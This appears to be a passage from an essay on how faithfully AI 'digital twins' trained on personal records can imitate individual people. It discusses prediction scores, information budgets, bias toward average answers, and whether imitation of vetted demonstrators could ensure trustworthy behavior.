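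The predictor, called LongNAP, reads the last 16 descriptions and predicts the next eight. It first writes a brief guess about what the person is doing, then uses the guess to search its notes on that person's past. It revises the guess using what it finds, then writes its predictions. A second language model rates, from 0 to 1, how similar the predictions are to what the person did, and reinforcement learning trains LongNAP to make predictions that get higher ratings. The researchers trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on each person's first two weeks and tested it on their fourth.

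LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.21 for behavioral cloning with the same base model and data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.26 without the person's history and 0.27 with relevant excerpts from it. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means the predicted and actual sequences shared their main actions but differed in detail. That share rose to 26% among the 10% of cases in which its repeated predictions agreed most.

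To test the method on strangers, Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on ten people and evaluated it on five others. The model could search the five people's histories but had not trained on them, and it averaged 0.26. Models trained on those five people's own data averaged 0.38. Training on two weeks of a person's own behavior therefore added about 0.12, while training on ten strangers put the model only 0.03 ahead of Gemini. Training on thousands of strangers might have helped more.

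These scores are hard to read as measures of fidelity because nobody knows what a perfect copy would score. Survey researchers can check a person's consistency by asking the same question twice, but they can't rerun a day of someone's life to see whether the person would make the same choices. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), a study of online shopping, notes that shoppers make choices they might not repeat an hour later.

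LongNAP is also trained toward a different goal than an imitator. Suppose that after lunch someone checks email 60% of the time and calls a relative 40% of the time. To get the highest average rating, a model should predict email every day, whereas a faithful imitator would make the call on about 40% of days. Christiano had considered this kind of training as a way around the problems of exact imitation. In LongNAP it produced much better guesses than cloning did, but a model can guess well without matching how often the person does each thing.

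### How much information a person gives off

A rough budget shows how much of a person these records could contain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist produces two words a second, at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives

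2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

The estimated rates were similar in expert video game play, memory contests and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. These estimates count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that which key someone presses counts, but not how hard they press it.

At 16 waking hours a day, this rate comes to 2.1 × 10⁸ bits a year, or about 26 megabytes. The table applies the same rate to other records, except that it allows up to three bits per questionnaire answer and one bit per letter of the interview.

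| Record of one person | Hours | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questionnaire answers | 2.4 | 190 bytes |
| Interview transcript | 2 | 4 kilobytes |
| 28 days of phone use | 92 | 410 kilobytes |
| One working year at a computer | 2,000 | 9 megabytes |
| One waking year | 5,840 | 26 megabytes |
| 80 waking years | 467,000 | 2.1 gigabytes |

The longer records probably contain much less than this, since people seldom act at full speed and make few decisions while scrolling through a phone. Even so, the interview holds less than 1/6,000 of what a person could express in a year. The earlier calculations allowed a million bits for describing one person's conduct. The transcript contains about 32,000 bits, so it could supply at most about 3% of that description, even if every word revealed something new about the speaker.

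A month of phone use could exceed a million bits, but most of them would describe the person's circumstances. A message about a late train mainly conveys information about the train. Repetition reduces the useful part further. Suppose someone makes the same two-way choice a million times, at random and with a fixed probability. The record may hold up to a million bits, yet it determines that probability only to about one part in a thousand. What it reveals about the person is roughly

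½ log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 10 bits.

Recording more of someone's routine is a poor way to learn their character, and observing them in a new kind of situation can reveal more about it than another thousand hours of the same routine. This may be why adding survey answers to the interviews improved accuracy more than the last 96 minutes of interview did.

### What a model of other people can supply

Much of what the interviews leave out must come from the language model's knowledge of people in general. This knowledge can help a model learn more from a short record. In chess, knowledge of players in general cut the number of games needed to model one player from 5,000 to 20. Ye and colleagues found a similar benefit with Chiron, a model trained to predict people's responses from their records. Given the same records, Chiron did better than leading language models, even on people and questionnaires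 that were not in that training.

It does so by assuming that the person resembles others with similar answers. This reduces average error but makes the twins more alike. In the 19 new studies, twins' answers varied less than those of the real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. Twins were also less accurate for people with strong political views than for moderates.

This is a serious fault for Cohen's purpose, because the builders would choose a demonstrator for being unusual. Suppose they pick people whose honesty is two standard deviations above the mean, higher than that of about 98% of the population, and suppose twins vary in honesty as much as people do. If the twins' honesty had a correlation of 0.20 with the people's, the twins would average only 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, more honest than about 66% of people. With a correlation of 0.8, they would average 1.6 standard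 deviations above it, more honest than about 95% of people.

Collecting more personal data has limits, even if the record covers a whole life. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of digital twins built from survey panels, describes every twin as lossy because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Someone who takes one action every ten waking seconds for 80 years takes about 168 million actions. If none of them is catastrophic, a complete record would show with 95% confidence only that the person's rate of catastrophic actions is below one in 56 million. At a rate just below that limit, a thousand copies taking 10,000 actions a day each could still cause a catastrophe about every six days.

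Only a small part of a person's record shows how they respond to serious temptation, because serious temptations are rare. If someone has refused all five of the large bribes they were ever offered, the refusals alone are compatible with a 45% chance of accepting the next one. Friends would usually say the chance is lower, because they have seen the person return a lost wallet or admit an expensive mistake. They assume that honesty carries over from one situation to another, and an imitator would need to learn how far that is true of this person.

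### Moral choices outside the data

The most impressive results on moral judgment concern averages. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios, from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. Because this correlation is across scenarios, it shows that the model could predict which acts most people consider worse, but not that a model can distinguish one person's moral judgments from another's.

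The interview study provides the closest test of individual behavior because its participants also played five economic games for real money. In these games, people decide how much to share with a stranger, whether to return a stranger's trust, and whether to cooperate at some cost to themselves. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
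|---|---|
| The person, two weeks apart | 0.21 |
| Demographic information | 0.27 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |

Two-hour interviews about people's lives and values did not help predict how they would treat a stranger when money was at stake. Simulations given survey answers ranked people less accurately than simulations given only demographic information. A smaller model trained directly on participants' responses had an error of 0.24 with the interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographics alone, but it achieved this by predicting nearly the same answer for everyone.

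Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. Some people are generous mainly when others can see it, and they may describe themselves much as people who are generous in private do. This difference matters to anyone choosing a demonstrator. Park and colleagues propose adding records of observed behavior, which at least show what people do outside interviews.

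The twins also err in consistent directions. Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations where one answer was more socially desirable, and their twins seemed to favor that answer. The twins were also more inclined than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins, so at least 41% of people had a twin that made the opposite choice.

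A builder might prefer twins that are kinder and more reasonable than the people they imitate. But their good behavior would come from the base model and the company that trained it, so vetting those people would provide little assurance about how the twins will behave.

Some evidence suggests that behavior carries over to new tasks, but none of it concerns moral behavior. *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces* (2026) used records from a pressure-washing game. How players moved through two early levels helped predict how they would move through a later one, while summaries of how much they had cleaned helped little. According to the paper, the method should work only when tasks share a structure. Nobody knows whether padding an expense claim and stealing from a pension fund share enough structure for one to predict the other.

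The existing tests are also short and impersonal. *Identity from the Outside* points out that the interview study compared recorded answers but did not show the simulations to people who knew the participants. A spouse or longtime colleague might notice at once that the participant would never have made a decision the simulation made.

A more direct test would follow people as they take on new responsibilities. Researchers could record volunteers who were about to take jobs with control over money, freeze a model of each, and compare its predictions with the person's behavior over the following years. If one in a hundred misused the money, a study of 1,052 people would contain about ten cases, barely enough to tell whether the models had predicted them.
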